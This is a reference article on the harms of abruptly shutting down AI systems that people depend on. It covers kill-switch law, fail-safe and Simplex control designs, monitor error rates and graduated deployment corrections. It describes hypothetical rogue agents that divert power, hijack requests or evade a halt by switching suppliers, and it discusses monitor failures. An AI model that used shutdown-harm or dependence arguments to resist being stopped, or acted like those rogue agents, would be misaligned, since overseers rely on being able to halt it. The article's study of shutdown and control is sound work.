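# Harms from abruptly shutting down AI systems that others depend on

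## What is lost when an AI system stops suddenly

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have required developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to be able to shut them down promptly. One clause would have required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk that the shutdown "could cause disruptions to critical infrastructure". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt running machines, Perez (2026) regards the bill as the first AI proposal to recognise that stopping a system can itself cause harm.

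The concern behind the clause reaches well beyond infrastructure. Firms, public offices and private users hand work to AI systems and rearrange their own affairs around the result. The objection to switching such a system off at a stroke runs as follows:

1. Other people and systems depend on the AI system.
2. A sudden stop removes what the system did for them faster than they can replace it.
3. So the stop causes harm, and whoever decides on it has to count that harm.

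The harm from a sudden shutdown depends mostly on how much notice users get compared with how long they need to adapt. An hour's notice is enough for a firm that has a second supplier under contract, but not for one that needs a month to retrain its staff. A sudden shutdown may also do less harm if users have had little time to become dependent on the system. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez recounts that the company could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* describes the United Kingdom as cut off without any warning. But one of the two models, Fable 5, had been public for only three days, so users had had little time to come to depend on it.

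Newer proposals for an AI "kill switch" face the same objection. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio, interviewed for ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warned that if a model suddenly became unavailable, the work built on it "could be disrupted overnight". He also warned that a switch that trips too easily could itself cause economic harm.

Whether to stop a system depends on what it would do if left running, as well as on the harm from stopping it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two cases in which authorities might need to shut down a data centre fast: a rogue autonomous AI is running there, or an attacker is using an AI for a large-scale cyberattack. In either case, the shutdown could be right even though it would harm a hospital that rented computing in the same building.

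Even with an escalator, people can be harmed by a sudden stop or by a failure to stop it. The emergency button stops the steps at once, which can injure riders, so ordinary halts use a "glide stop" that slows them gradually. But Perez also describes a case from February 2026 in which a man was caught at the foot of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, nobody pressed the button, and he died ten days later.

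Some evidence suggests that failures to stop are common with AI too. Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents the study kept. But that figure doesn't show which error is worse, because a collection of harms attributed to AI systems probably includes few cases where a system was working well and removing it did the damage.

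### Terms

Much of the vocabulary comes from safety engineering.

- An *abrupt shutdown* ends an AI system's operation, or access to it, with too little notice for those who depend on it to switch to something else. A supplier withdraws a model on Friday evening, and on Saturday its customers' help desks have nothing to answer with.
- *Dependence* is the state in which a user or another system cannot do its work to an acceptable standard without the AI system. A translation bureau that has let its translators go is dependent; one that uses the model to check their drafts probably is not.
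- A *stop mandate* is a legal duty to be able to halt an AI system, or a legal power to order it halted. The California Legislature voted for such a duty in 2024.
- A *safe state* is a condition in which a system can remain without causing unacceptable harm, like a lift standing at a floor with its doors open.
- A *fail-safe* design is one in which a fault leads to a safe state, usually by stopping. A fuel valve that springs shut when it loses power is an example.
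- A *fail-operational* design keeps an essential function going after a fault, because stopping would itself be dangerous, as when a second computer takes over an aircraft's flight controls.
- *Graceful degradation* means losing functions in a planned order and keeping the most important ones longest: an overloaded hospital assistant stops drafting letters but still warns of drug interactions.
- A *fallback* is the person, simpler system or earlier model that takes over when the AI system stops, such as a dispatcher with a telephone and a map.
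- A *wind-down* is the period between the decision to stop and full cessation, for instance the three months a supplier gives its customers to move off a model.
- A *spurious trip* is a protective shutdown that goes off when there is no real danger. A monitor mistakes a holiday rush of payments for an attack and cuts off a bank's model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *fail safe* as a way of ending functions that prevents damage to "specified" resources, data, property and lives. Whether a design is fail-safe therefore depends on what has been specified. A data centre that powers down without harming its servers is fail-safe for the servers, but its customers may not be among the specified interests. ISO/IEC (2016), in a working draft on fault tolerance, comes closer to the concern here by stating that however an application ends, its ending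 should not damage the parts of the system that rely on it.

The same draft treats graceful degradation as another name for "fail-soft". NIST's *fail soft* entry requires only that the functions which end be non-essential. Electropedia's *fail-soft* entry (2015), from the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), adds that the termination is "prioritized" and "gradual".

The engineering terms "safe failure" and "safe state" need care when others depend on the system. The definition of "safe failure" in the standard IEC 61508-4, as reproduced by the equipment maker Schneider Electric, includes a fault that triggers the safety function needlessly. The label fits as long as the stoppage harms nobody, but a needless shutdown is still a failure for anyone who needed the system. "Safe state" is also hard to apply to AI. The European Union's AI Act requires that high-risk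 systems can come to "a halt in a safe state", but Perez points out that the Act does not define one.

### Model, service, application, data centre

"Switching off the AI" can mean shutting down any of four things, and each shutdown cuts off different people. A model is the trained network. A service lets customers send requests to a supplier's hosted models. An application is a product built on a model, and a data centre is the building that houses the machines they all run on.

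| What stops | Who loses it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A model | Everyone whose product or work calls that model | The supplier's other models; instructions the model has already issued |
| A service | All customers of that supplier, whichever of its models they use | Copies of a model that other companies host |
| An application | The users of that one product | The model underneath, for everyone else who calls it |
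| A data centre | Everyone with work in the building, including those with no link to the dangerous system | Copies and backups in other data centres |

Perez makes a finer distinction, between six places where a halt can take effect: the model, its links to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. A halt at any one of these leaves something running or unfinished. If the supplier stops the model, the program that was using it keeps running and has already sent requests to other systems. Shutting down the program's server instead does much less harm to dependents, because the model remains available to all its other users.

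Shutdowns also differ in how many people they affect. According to Mondaq, the simplest way to stop a cloud system is to disconnect one user from a data centre or to shut the data centre down, which would disrupt far more people. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, quoted in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, thinks a stop could be "trivially easy" in a single building. The article adds that a global stop might go as far as shutting down the internet, on which nearly everyone depends.

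In the same article, the law professor Thinh Nguyen explains that stopping one model may not stop an agent. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", a small surrounding program, and a harness that loses its connection to one supplier can switch to another. Nguyen says this makes a rogue agent harder to halt. It also protects ordinary firms, because a firm whose software can change suppliers in an afternoon loses little when one stops service, provided the replacement model does the work well enough.

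Some users cannot replace the system they lose. When a company discontinues an AI companion, an application that people talk to as a friend or partner, the underlying model may still run well for others. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) finds few expectations that companies provide continuity plans, help with the transition or a wind-down procedure, and no industry standards that would let users move a companion to another platform. Companion users are still dependents, though they fit the definition of dependence awkwardly because what they lose is not exactly work.

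### How the harm arises

A physical process can lose its controller. Perez contrasts the escalator with a chemical plant, whose equipment contains heat, pressure and reactive material. An abrupt halt may release them all at once, as a runaway reaction or a cloud of toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a fixed sequence. If an AI system controlled such a plant, switching off the AI would not switch off the plant. The heat and pressure would go unregulated until a fallback took over or the plant's protective system brought it to a safe state.

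The harm of stopping an AI system is the difference between what happens with the stop and what would have happened without it. It is easy to overstate this harm by including damage the system itself caused. In one of Perez's hypothetical scenarios, a misaligned agent (one pursuing aims its operators did not intend) diverts electricity to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants take days to regain their capacity. The agent caused that water shortage, and stopping it does less harm than letting it continue.

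The usual loss is that work stops. Orders wait, customers get no reply, and software goes unrepaired. A firm can make up some of this later, but half-finished work causes more trouble than work not begun. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is stopped after sending a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to halt. If it guesses wrong, it pays twice or not at all.

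These losses grow when many users depend on the same supplier. If a bank has an outage because its AI model stops, customers can use another bank unless that one relies on the same model. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more exposed because large ones have the resources to invest in a wide range of models, while small ones are likely to depend on the same few. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) adds that safeguards that look separate may fail together if they rely on the same communications, infrastructure or information, so the number of backups is less informative than what they depend on. For example, a firm that buys AI products from three vendors has no fallback if all three vendors use the same model.

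The size of this effect is hard to estimate. The Indian Express (2026) reports that, because power grids and financial systems are so closely connected, an abrupt AI shutdown could disrupt daily life and might enable cyberattacks, but it gives no example. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) quotes a scenario in which AI systems have seized control of energy supplies, nations remove AI from critical infrastructure, and public services degrade as a result. The paper's economic estimate for this scenario has 5 to 15 percent of electricity demand in the EU and the United States going unmet for three months, at $10,000 to $15,000 of lost value per megawatt-hour. This estimate covers the blackouts but includes no separate figure for the damage from removing the AI.

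Finally, people may have to take over without enough time or practice. A dispatcher who did the job by hand last week may still need twenty minutes to find out what the system was doing when it stopped. Another may have a whole day to prepare but no longer know how to do the job by hand. Advance notice gives people more time, but it does little to make up for a lack of practice.

An early and extreme form of this worry comes from Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems. Joy read the passage in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book that quoted it and named its author only on the next page. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) recalls being troubled most by this passage. He called Kaczynski's actions murderous and, in his view, criminally insane,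 but "saw some merit in the reasoning in this single passage".

According to this argument, people lose power to machines gradually, without deciding to surrender it or having it seized. Machines make better decisions than people do, so people leave more decisions to them. In time, the decisions needed to keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. By then, nobody can simply turn the machines off, because people will be "so dependent on them that turning them off would amount to suicide".

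This is a stronger claim than the objection to abrupt shutdown. If Kaczynski were right, a gradual shutdown would be no better than an abrupt one, because a year's warning would not restore people's lost ability to make the decisions. That conclusion also requires that nobody keeps the old skills alive or can rebuild them. Kaczynski gives no evidence for this in the passage, and says only that humanity "might easily" drift into such a position. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a milder form of dependence, in which an organisation has the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but no workable alternative to it. They do not think this outcome is inevitable. Independent fallback systems, retained human expertise and tested changeover procedures all reduce the harm from an interruption, but an organisation has to pay for them while the AI system is still working and nobody seems to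 need them.

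## Engineering theory: which systems can safely be stopped

Engineers who design controllers for dangerous machines have to decide in advance what happens when a controller fails. They usually ask whether the machine has a safe state it can reach in time. If so, a fail-safe design is enough; otherwise, the design has to be fail-operational.

A mechanical press can safely be stopped because its danger comes from the moving ram. Once a brake has stopped the ram, the press can stand idle for a month. An aircraft also has a safe state, parked with its engines off, but in flight it may be an hour from a runway, so its flight controls have to keep working despite a fault for that hour.

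Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, compared how engineers use terms such as "safe state" and "fail-safe". They credit Hermann Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, with the point that a safe state is a condition of the thing being controlled, and not of the computer that controls it. This matters for AI because a supplier can confirm that its model has stopped without knowing the state of the hospital wards or payment queues that relied on it. They also quote the International Atomic Energy Agency, which holds that a component is fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and situation. For example, a train that brakes to a halt when its signalling fails is safe on open track, but much less safe if it is on fire in a tunnel.

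One of their examples is a steering system in which two electric motors, A and B, turn the wheels on electronic command. After a certain fault, motor A applies no torque, which means it has failed safely. If motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, the steering as a whole is "fail-operational". If B can supply less, but still enough to drive safely, the steering is "fail-degraded". If B can't supply even that much, the car is in danger even though motor A failed as its designers intended. An AI model that shuts down cleanly on command is like motor A, and its users are safe only if they have a backup that can take over enough of its work.

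Stolte and colleagues reserve "fail-operational" for systems that keep their full performance after a fault, while Kopetz requires only a minimal level of service. Kopetz's looser definition suits AI services better, since few fallbacks will match the model they replace. "Graceful degradation" has a separate meaning in machine learning. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) uses it for limiting the loss of performance when a model receives data unlike its training data, which has little to do with switching the model off.

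The test also depends on what counts as harm. In ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, harm means physical injury or damage to people's health. Stolte and colleagues note that this leaves out damage to property and reputation. By that definition, a sudden shutdown that cost a thousand firms a week's revenue but injured nobody would count as reaching a safe state. Anyone applying the engineering test to AI has to decide whether to keep this definition of harm.

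### How long there is to reach a safe state

ISO 26262 calls the time limit the fault-tolerant time interval. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains it as the time after which a failure becomes critical, so the vehicle must reach a safe state before the interval ends. Detecting the fault and responding to it both use up part of the interval. If the vehicle can't reach a safe state in time, it needs emergency operation, a temporary mode that keeps it safe until it does. For example, a car that loses one of its two steering computers might use the other to drive at reduced speed to the next exit.

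The same arithmetic applies to people who depend on an AI system. Suppose an ambulance service can leave calls unassigned for two minutes before a patient is likely to suffer, and its dispatchers need twenty minutes to take over by hand. Something has to assign ambulances for the other eighteen minutes, which could be the AI system itself, under restriction, or a crude program that sends the nearest vehicle. If the service can cut the changeover to ninety seconds, it can tolerate an immediate stop.

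Sometimes a vehicle can't reach a safe state. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, uses the term *minimal risk condition* for the state a vehicle should reach when it cannot complete its trip. Stolte and colleagues report that a draft of ISO 21448 equates this condition with a safe state, while the technical report ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes the two. They agree with ISO/TR 4804 because a vehicle in a minimal risk condition may still pose more risk than people accept. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a live traffic lane is less likely to make a driving mistake, but another car is more likely to hit it.

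*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) finds that ISO 21448 does not specify who or what brings the vehicle to that condition, whereas ISO/TR 4804 gives the task to the automated driving system. If the driving system has to perform the manoeuvre, cutting its power removes the means of reaching the minimal risk condition. Stolte and colleagues describe a design that avoids this problem. While the car drives normally, its main software keeps sending an emergency path and speed profile to a separate subsystem called Safe Halt, which therefore already has a plan when the main software fails. An AI agent could similarly keep an up-to-date list of its unfinished tasks where its human replacements can read it.

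Machinery standards distinguish a stop that removes power immediately from a controlled stop, which keeps the power on until the machine comes to rest.

### The Simplex architecture and runtime assurance

A well-known design for using a controller that nobody can fully verify is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 article. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral committee Sha chaired, describes it as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. It has an advanced controller, a simple verified controller, and a monitor that decides which of them is in charge. In each control cycle:

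1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could still keep the machine safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the monitor rejects the action and hands control to the simple controller.
5. When the machine has settled down, the monitor may hand control back.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified BubbleSort, a slow sorting program, but can't verify a much faster one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter any item. A timer limits how long it can run, and a quick test checks whether the result is in order. If the fast program runs out of time or fails the check, BubbleSort sorts the list instead, so the final result is always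 correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program.

Machines are harder because there may be no way to check whether a command is correct. Sha instead checks whether the machine would still be recoverable after the command. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies all safety constraints and operating limits. The *recoverable* states are a subset of the admissible ones, and from any state in this subset, the simple controller can keep the machine within the subset from then on. A car travelling at motorway speed ten metres from a wall is in an admissible state because it hasn't hit anything, but not a recoverable one.

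The monitor therefore has to act before the last recoverable moment. A common method is to shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks. Suppose a vehicle approaches a wall at its top speed of 20 metres per second, and its simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The vehicle needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the vehicle may travel 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to hand control to the simple controller 42 metres from the wall. With brakes twice as strong, the monitor could wait until 22 metres. A better fallback lets the advanced controller do more before the monitor has to stop it.

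Returning control too early can also cause problems. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the system to stay under the simple controller long enough to stabilise before the monitor switches back.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747, which had by then been in use for over 25 years. Sha argues that, to get the full benefit of the secondary controller, the normal controller should keep the 777 within the flight conditions in which the secondary controller could keep it stable. Few organisations that adopt AI observe such a limit. A support desk whose staff can answer 2,000 messages a day may use an AI system to grow to 50,000. Its staff could then no longer take over if the system stopped, and an abrupt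 stop would do more harm as the business grew.

The design's guarantee holds only if the simple controller runs on time and faults in the advanced software cannot corrupt it. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. The guarantee no longer holds if a fault in the operating system crashes the monitor or the simple controller.

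Runtime assurance extends the idea to a wider family of designs. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which automatically prevents aircraft from hitting the ground. Its backup is a single predefined manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull, which can't complete the mission but gets the aircraft out of immediate danger. A fallback may therefore be far simpler than the system it replaces, if someone can do the rest of the work later.

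Engineers disagree about how much they need to prove about the backup. According to the same survey, one school requires extensive verification of the backup controller, the monitor and the switching logic, while another assumes nothing about the backup's safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, take the second approach, replacing advance proof of the backup with checks during operation. They prove that the system remains safe even if both controllers sometimes issue unsafe commands. In one of their case studies, neural networks steer groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions. According to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), such designs check whole sequences of commands as they arise, and fall back on a stored safe sequence if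 the check runs out of time. The paper concludes that safe switching still depends on how well engineers can describe the states from which the backup can recover.

### When the advanced controller is a language model

Suppose the advanced controller is a general language model that answers a hospital's messages or runs a firm's purchasing. BubbleSort does the same job as the faster algorithm, only more slowly, but no simple verified program can write the hospital's replies. A simple program could do part of the work, such as forwarding every message that mentions chest pain to a nurse and holding the rest. Like the roll and pull of Auto GCAS, this would deal with the urgent danger but leave the ordinary work undone. The hospital could tolerate that for a day, but perhaps not for a month.

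The monitor is a harder problem. A program can quickly check whether a list is in order, and engineers can calculate where a braking car will stop, but no comparable method predicts how a supplier will respond to a purchasing agent's email. The recoverable states also have no agreed boundary, because whether a firm can recover from a bad order depends on its cash and on other people's goodwill. A second language model could serve as the monitor, but the monitor is the part of the design that most needs verification, and a second model would be as hard to verify as the first.

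Black-Box Simplex removes some of this difficulty because the backup, which could be an older model or a tired human, needs no proof of reliability. But the method still needs a dependable check on each proposed action, and Mehmood and colleagues tested it on dangers that a program can define, such as two aircraft coming too close. It would work best for language models when their actions have similarly definite limits, such as making payments or adjusting a pump's settings.

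Sha also gives the example of a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient is a component that nobody can verify, so the pump must limit the dose to stay safe whatever the patient does. An office can likewise cap what an AI agent spends or bar it from deleting records. Such limits reduce the damage a running system can do, and so the need for an emergency stop, but they don't help the people who lose the service if it is stopped.

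Many firms will turn instead to a second language model from another supplier. This helps if the first supplier withdraws its model, but it protects less than it seems to. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of class slides on Sha's article, Foo summarises Sha as finding that spreading resources over diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. The key is a simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions going. A second language model adds diversity but not that core, because it is complex too.

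### The error costs of a stop function

A stop function can fail when it is needed or trigger when it isn't. Engineers reduce these errors by combining several channels, each a complete chain from sensor to shutdown. In a one-out-of-two arrangement, either channel can stop the machine alone. In two-out-of-two, both must signal a stop, and in two-out-of-three, any two must.

The following table assumes that channels fail independently. Each channel suffers hidden dangerous failures at a rate of *a* = 0.02 per year and trips spuriously at a rate of *s* = 0.1 per year. The time between tests is *T* = 1 year, and repair after a spurious trip takes *r* = 1 day (1/365 of a year).

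| Arrangement | Average chance of failing when needed | Spurious trips per year |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | *aT*/2 = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1, or one in 10 years |
| One-out-of-two | (*aT*)²/3 ≈ 0.00013 | 2*s* = 0.2, or one in 5 years |
| Two-out-of-two | *aT* = 0.02 | 2*s*²*r* ≈ 0.000055, or one in about 18,000 years |
| Two-out-of-three | (*aT*)² = 0.0004 | 6*s*²*r* ≈ 0.00016, or one in about 6,000 years |

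The formulas are fairly easy to derive. A single channel has about an *aT* chance of failing between two tests and, if it fails, stays broken for half the interval on average, so its average chance of being broken is *aT*/2. The probability that two channels have both failed by time *t* is (*at*)², which averages (*aT*)²/3 over the interval. A two-out-of-two system is disabled if either channel fails, so its chance of failure is twice that of one channel. A two-out-of-three system is disabled if both channels in any of its three pairs fail, so its chance of failure is 3 × (*aT*)²/3, or (*aT*)².

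The logic reverses for spurious trips. A one-out-of-two system stops the machine if either channel trips falsely, so its spurious trip rate is twice that of a single channel. In a two-out-of-two system, one channel has to trip (rate 2*s*) and the other has to trip before the first is repaired (probability about *sr*), so the rate is about 2*s*²*r*. In a two-out-of-three system, any of three channels can trip first and either of the other two can trip before the repair is finished, so the rate is about 6*s*²*r*.

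Standard texts agree with both columns of the table. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides for Rausand's textbook on safety-critical systems, derives the same four chances of failure on demand. The general formula for spurious trips in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* reduces to the table's four rates if common causes are left out, as do the formulas listed in Ye's *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (2020).

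Adding a second channel that can stop the machine alone, which makes a one-out-of-two system, reduces missed stops but adds needless ones. If a real danger arises once in ten years, the second channel prevents about 0.001 missed stops a year and adds 0.1 needless ones. Adding it is therefore worthwhile only if a missed stop is more than about a hundred times as bad as a needless one. A missed stop may well be ten thousand times as bad for a machine that is safe when stopped, but the ratio could be much smaller for an AI system that a hospital relies on. The same trade-off applies to legal powers. Two regulators who can each order a shutdown alone form a one-out-of-two system, and requiring both to agree makes it two-out-of-two.

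The advantage of a two-out-of-three system depends on its channels failing independently. If 10 percent of failures hit all channels at once, Ye's formulas with the same rates show the chance of failing when needed rising from 0.0004 to about 0.0013, and the spurious trip rate rising from one in 6,000 years to one in about 100. In a similar example by Lundteigen and Rausand, common causes account for about 87 percent of the result. Three AI monitors that share a base model or training data would probably fail together far more often than three pressure gauges.

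Repair time also matters. A variant formula in the refining journal PTQ (2024) replaces it with the test interval, which would suit cases where a false signal from one channel goes unnoticed until the next test. With the rates above, two-out-of-three then trips spuriously about once in 42 years. PTQ warns readers not to use its simple equations for real calculations of failure on demand. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists the standard's fuller equations, which include common causes and repair times. Lundteigen and Rausand also consider a one-out-of-two system that is wholly out of service during a month-long repair, and the unprotected repair contributes 57 times as much to the chance of failure as hidden faults do. A company that takes its kill switch offline for maintenance while the AI system keeps running would take the same kind of risk.

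All these formulas describe equipment that breaks at random and that a test can restore to good condition. An AI monitor can miss a new kind of attack without having broken, and next year's test will miss the attack too unless someone includes it. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to how often an AI stop function would fail, though the trade-off between the two errors remains.

Researchers who study spurious trips don't regard them as harmless, although IEC 61508 labels them "safe failures". Lundteigen and Rausand mention an airbag that goes off while someone is driving, and they list false demands such as sunlight setting off a fire detector. Ye adds that a high rate of spurious trips undermines operators' trust, so they may bypass the safety function temporarily or permanently. Too many spurious trips can therefore leave nobody able to stop the system when it needs to be stopped.

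### Accidents during shutdown and restart

Each trip also brings a shutdown and a restart, and chemical plants provide some evidence of the risks. In a safety digest, the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, calls both significantly more hazardous than normal operation. It cites an industry body's figure that incidents occur five times more often during start-up than in normal operation, and a 2010 study in which 50 percent of refinery incidents happened during start-ups, shutdowns and other infrequent events.

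An insurance engineer reached a similar view. Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, reports that 57 percent of the large losses in a 2016 analysis came mainly from operational failures. Of those, 63 percent, or about 36 percent of all the losses, occurred during transient operations such as shutdown, start-up and switching equipment. Start-up was by far the most common trigger.

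These figures support a gradual stop less strongly than they may seem to. The "five times" figure goes back to a 1992 survey of property losses, and Clarke's percentages cover only very costly accidents. AIChE's *Process Safety Beacon* (2005), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, counted only three start-ups of continuous plant among 38 major incidents that the CSB had investigated since 1998, though those three killed 22 people. That 8 percent share could still reflect a high rate, because plants spend little time starting up. If they spend 2 percent of their time doing so, major incidents are about four times as frequent per hour during start-up as at other times. More importantly, none of these sources separates sudden shutdowns from planned ones, or counts the accidents that a prompt shutdown prevented. They show that changing a plant's operating state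 is dangerous, but most of that evidence concerns restarting.

The individual cases show that a plant can be off without being safe. A safe state has to last, and someone has to keep checking that it does. At First Chemical Corporation in Mississippi in 2002, a distillation column had been shut down for five weeks. Workers believed it was isolated, but steam leaked through manual valves and heated the 1,200 gallons of chemical left inside until it exploded, injuring three people. Clarke describes a heat exchanger at a plant in Geismar, Louisiana, that had stood idle for 16 months and filled with propane unnoticed. In 2013 hot water flowed into it again, and about three minutes later it burst, killing two people.

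Restarting an AI agent carries a comparable risk. After a week's halt, its records no longer match the accounts, and it may repeat orders that staff have since placed by hand. Lack of practice increases the risk. Clarke observes that better automation lets plant operators work for years without a shutdown or an emergency. He recommends testing operators on emergency procedures every year, with a drill on each main scenario every three years. Although he warns of the dangers of shutdown, he says that nobody should penalise an operator for shutting down a unit when the situation has become too ambiguous.

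### Standards for AI in safety functions

In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, on functional safety and AI systems. As a technical report, it sets no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The second arrangement resembles Simplex, because the part engineers rely on for safety contains no AI.

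TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can assess the first class with existing functional-safety standards and the second with additional methods. No known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A general language model that made safety decisions on its own would probably belong in the third class. ISO and IEC have since been developing a successor, the technical specification TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements.

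## Decision theory: how fast to stop a system that is both dangerous and needed

Safety engineers settle most questions about stopping a machine before it goes into service. But if a company finds a dangerous fault in a model that thousands of customers already use, it has to decide what to do while the model is running. It can stop the model now, stop it tomorrow, or restrict part of it and keep the rest going.

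*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) was the first full treatment of this choice for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, it adapts the way cybersecurity teams respond to intrusions. A "deployment correction" is a restriction that a developer places on a model after releasing it. The framework covers only models that customers reach through a supplier's interface, because a developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

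### From restricting users to shutting down

O'Brien and colleagues sort the corrections into five categories. The last column below gives the likely effect on people who depend on the model.

| Correction | Examples | What dependents lose |
|---|---|---|
| User restrictions | Block suspected attackers, or serve only an approved list | Everything for those cut off, nothing for the rest |
| Frequency limits | Cap the number of requests per hour | Volume |
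| Capability restrictions | Filter outputs, or shorten the text the model can take in | Some tasks, including any that need long inputs |
| Use restrictions | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut access to outside tools | The whole service for the uses affected |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, or destroy it | Everything, perhaps for good |

The order roughly follows how much of the service disappears, which can differ from how much harm the correction does. A ban on high-stakes uses leaves most customers unaffected, but it covers applications such as self-driving cars, where O'Brien and colleagues say that removing the model could itself do significant harm. They treat the categories as tools that can be combined. The approved list is probably the most useful tool for those who depend on the system, because it lets a developer cut off the public while keeping access open for an ambulance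 service.

The framework includes three invented scenarios, and a list of customers approved in advance works less well in each successive one. In the first, a company discovers that hostile groups are running agents on its model, so it caps requests from everyone except the emergency services and energy firms on the list. In the second, attackers have learned to get past the model's filters. The company considers keeping the model available to approved customers, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model from everyone.

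In the third case, a model begins hijacking other users' requests around 1 a.m. An automatic limit cuts off all but the essential users, who keep getting irrelevant answers to about 15 percent of their requests. Staff finish their analysis at 5 a.m. and shut the model down completely. The exemption keeps the service running for the people who most need it, but also exposes them to the fault for the longest time.

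O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown is more likely than a targeted restriction to have severe downstream effects. It may break customers' applications and, in some industries, lead to "loss of life or significant economic harms". They therefore want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on a fallback beforehand and write it into their contracts. They concede that a contract may settle who is liable without preventing the harm, because a customer can sign it and still build a poor backup. If the fallback is an earlier model, it may have the same fault. In the third scenario, the company won't bring back older versions until it has checked them for the same behaviour.

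Later work has developed parts of this plan. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treats the disruption from a careless shutdown as an unsolved technical problem and calls for methods to minimise it. It also notes that researchers can't reproduce a result once the model behind it has changed or is no longer available. *SoK* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, includes manual operation and continuity of service in incident response, along with quarantining the faulty model and preserving evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes circuit breakers in stock markets, power grids and supply chains to limit how far an AI failure there would spread.

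*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) would forbid any deployment that creates dependencies which prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If such a dependency appears anyway, the operator must restore the ability to stop the AI system before it may continue with safety-relevant actions. People probably depend most on those actions, so enforcing this rule late could cause the disruption it was meant to avoid.

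Companies have adopted these ideas unevenly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's plans to revert a model to an earlier version or discontinue it, and to hold regular emergency drills. Perez found no provision for halting a running model in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One bill has borrowed the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework", but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still describes the response to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

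O'Brien and colleagues left open what concrete harm withdrawing a model would cause and which users would suffer most. A company needs some estimate of both to choose how quickly to withdraw it.

### A model of the wind-down

The following model is this reference's own illustration, and its figures are invented. While the system runs, it causes an expected loss of *H* per hour. Cutting it off immediately costs its dependents *C*. Giving them *w* hours of notice reduces that cost to *C*·exp(−*w*/*k*), so every *k* hours of notice cuts the remaining cost to about 37 percent of what it was. The total cost is

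*Hw* + *C*·exp(−*w*/*k*).

One more hour of notice costs *H* and saves about (*C*/*k*)·exp(−*w*/*k*). The best wind-down is the point at which these are equal:

*w* = *k*·ln(*C*/(*Hk*)).

If *Hk* is at least as large as *C*, even the first minute of notice causes more harm than it prevents, so the best *w* is zero.

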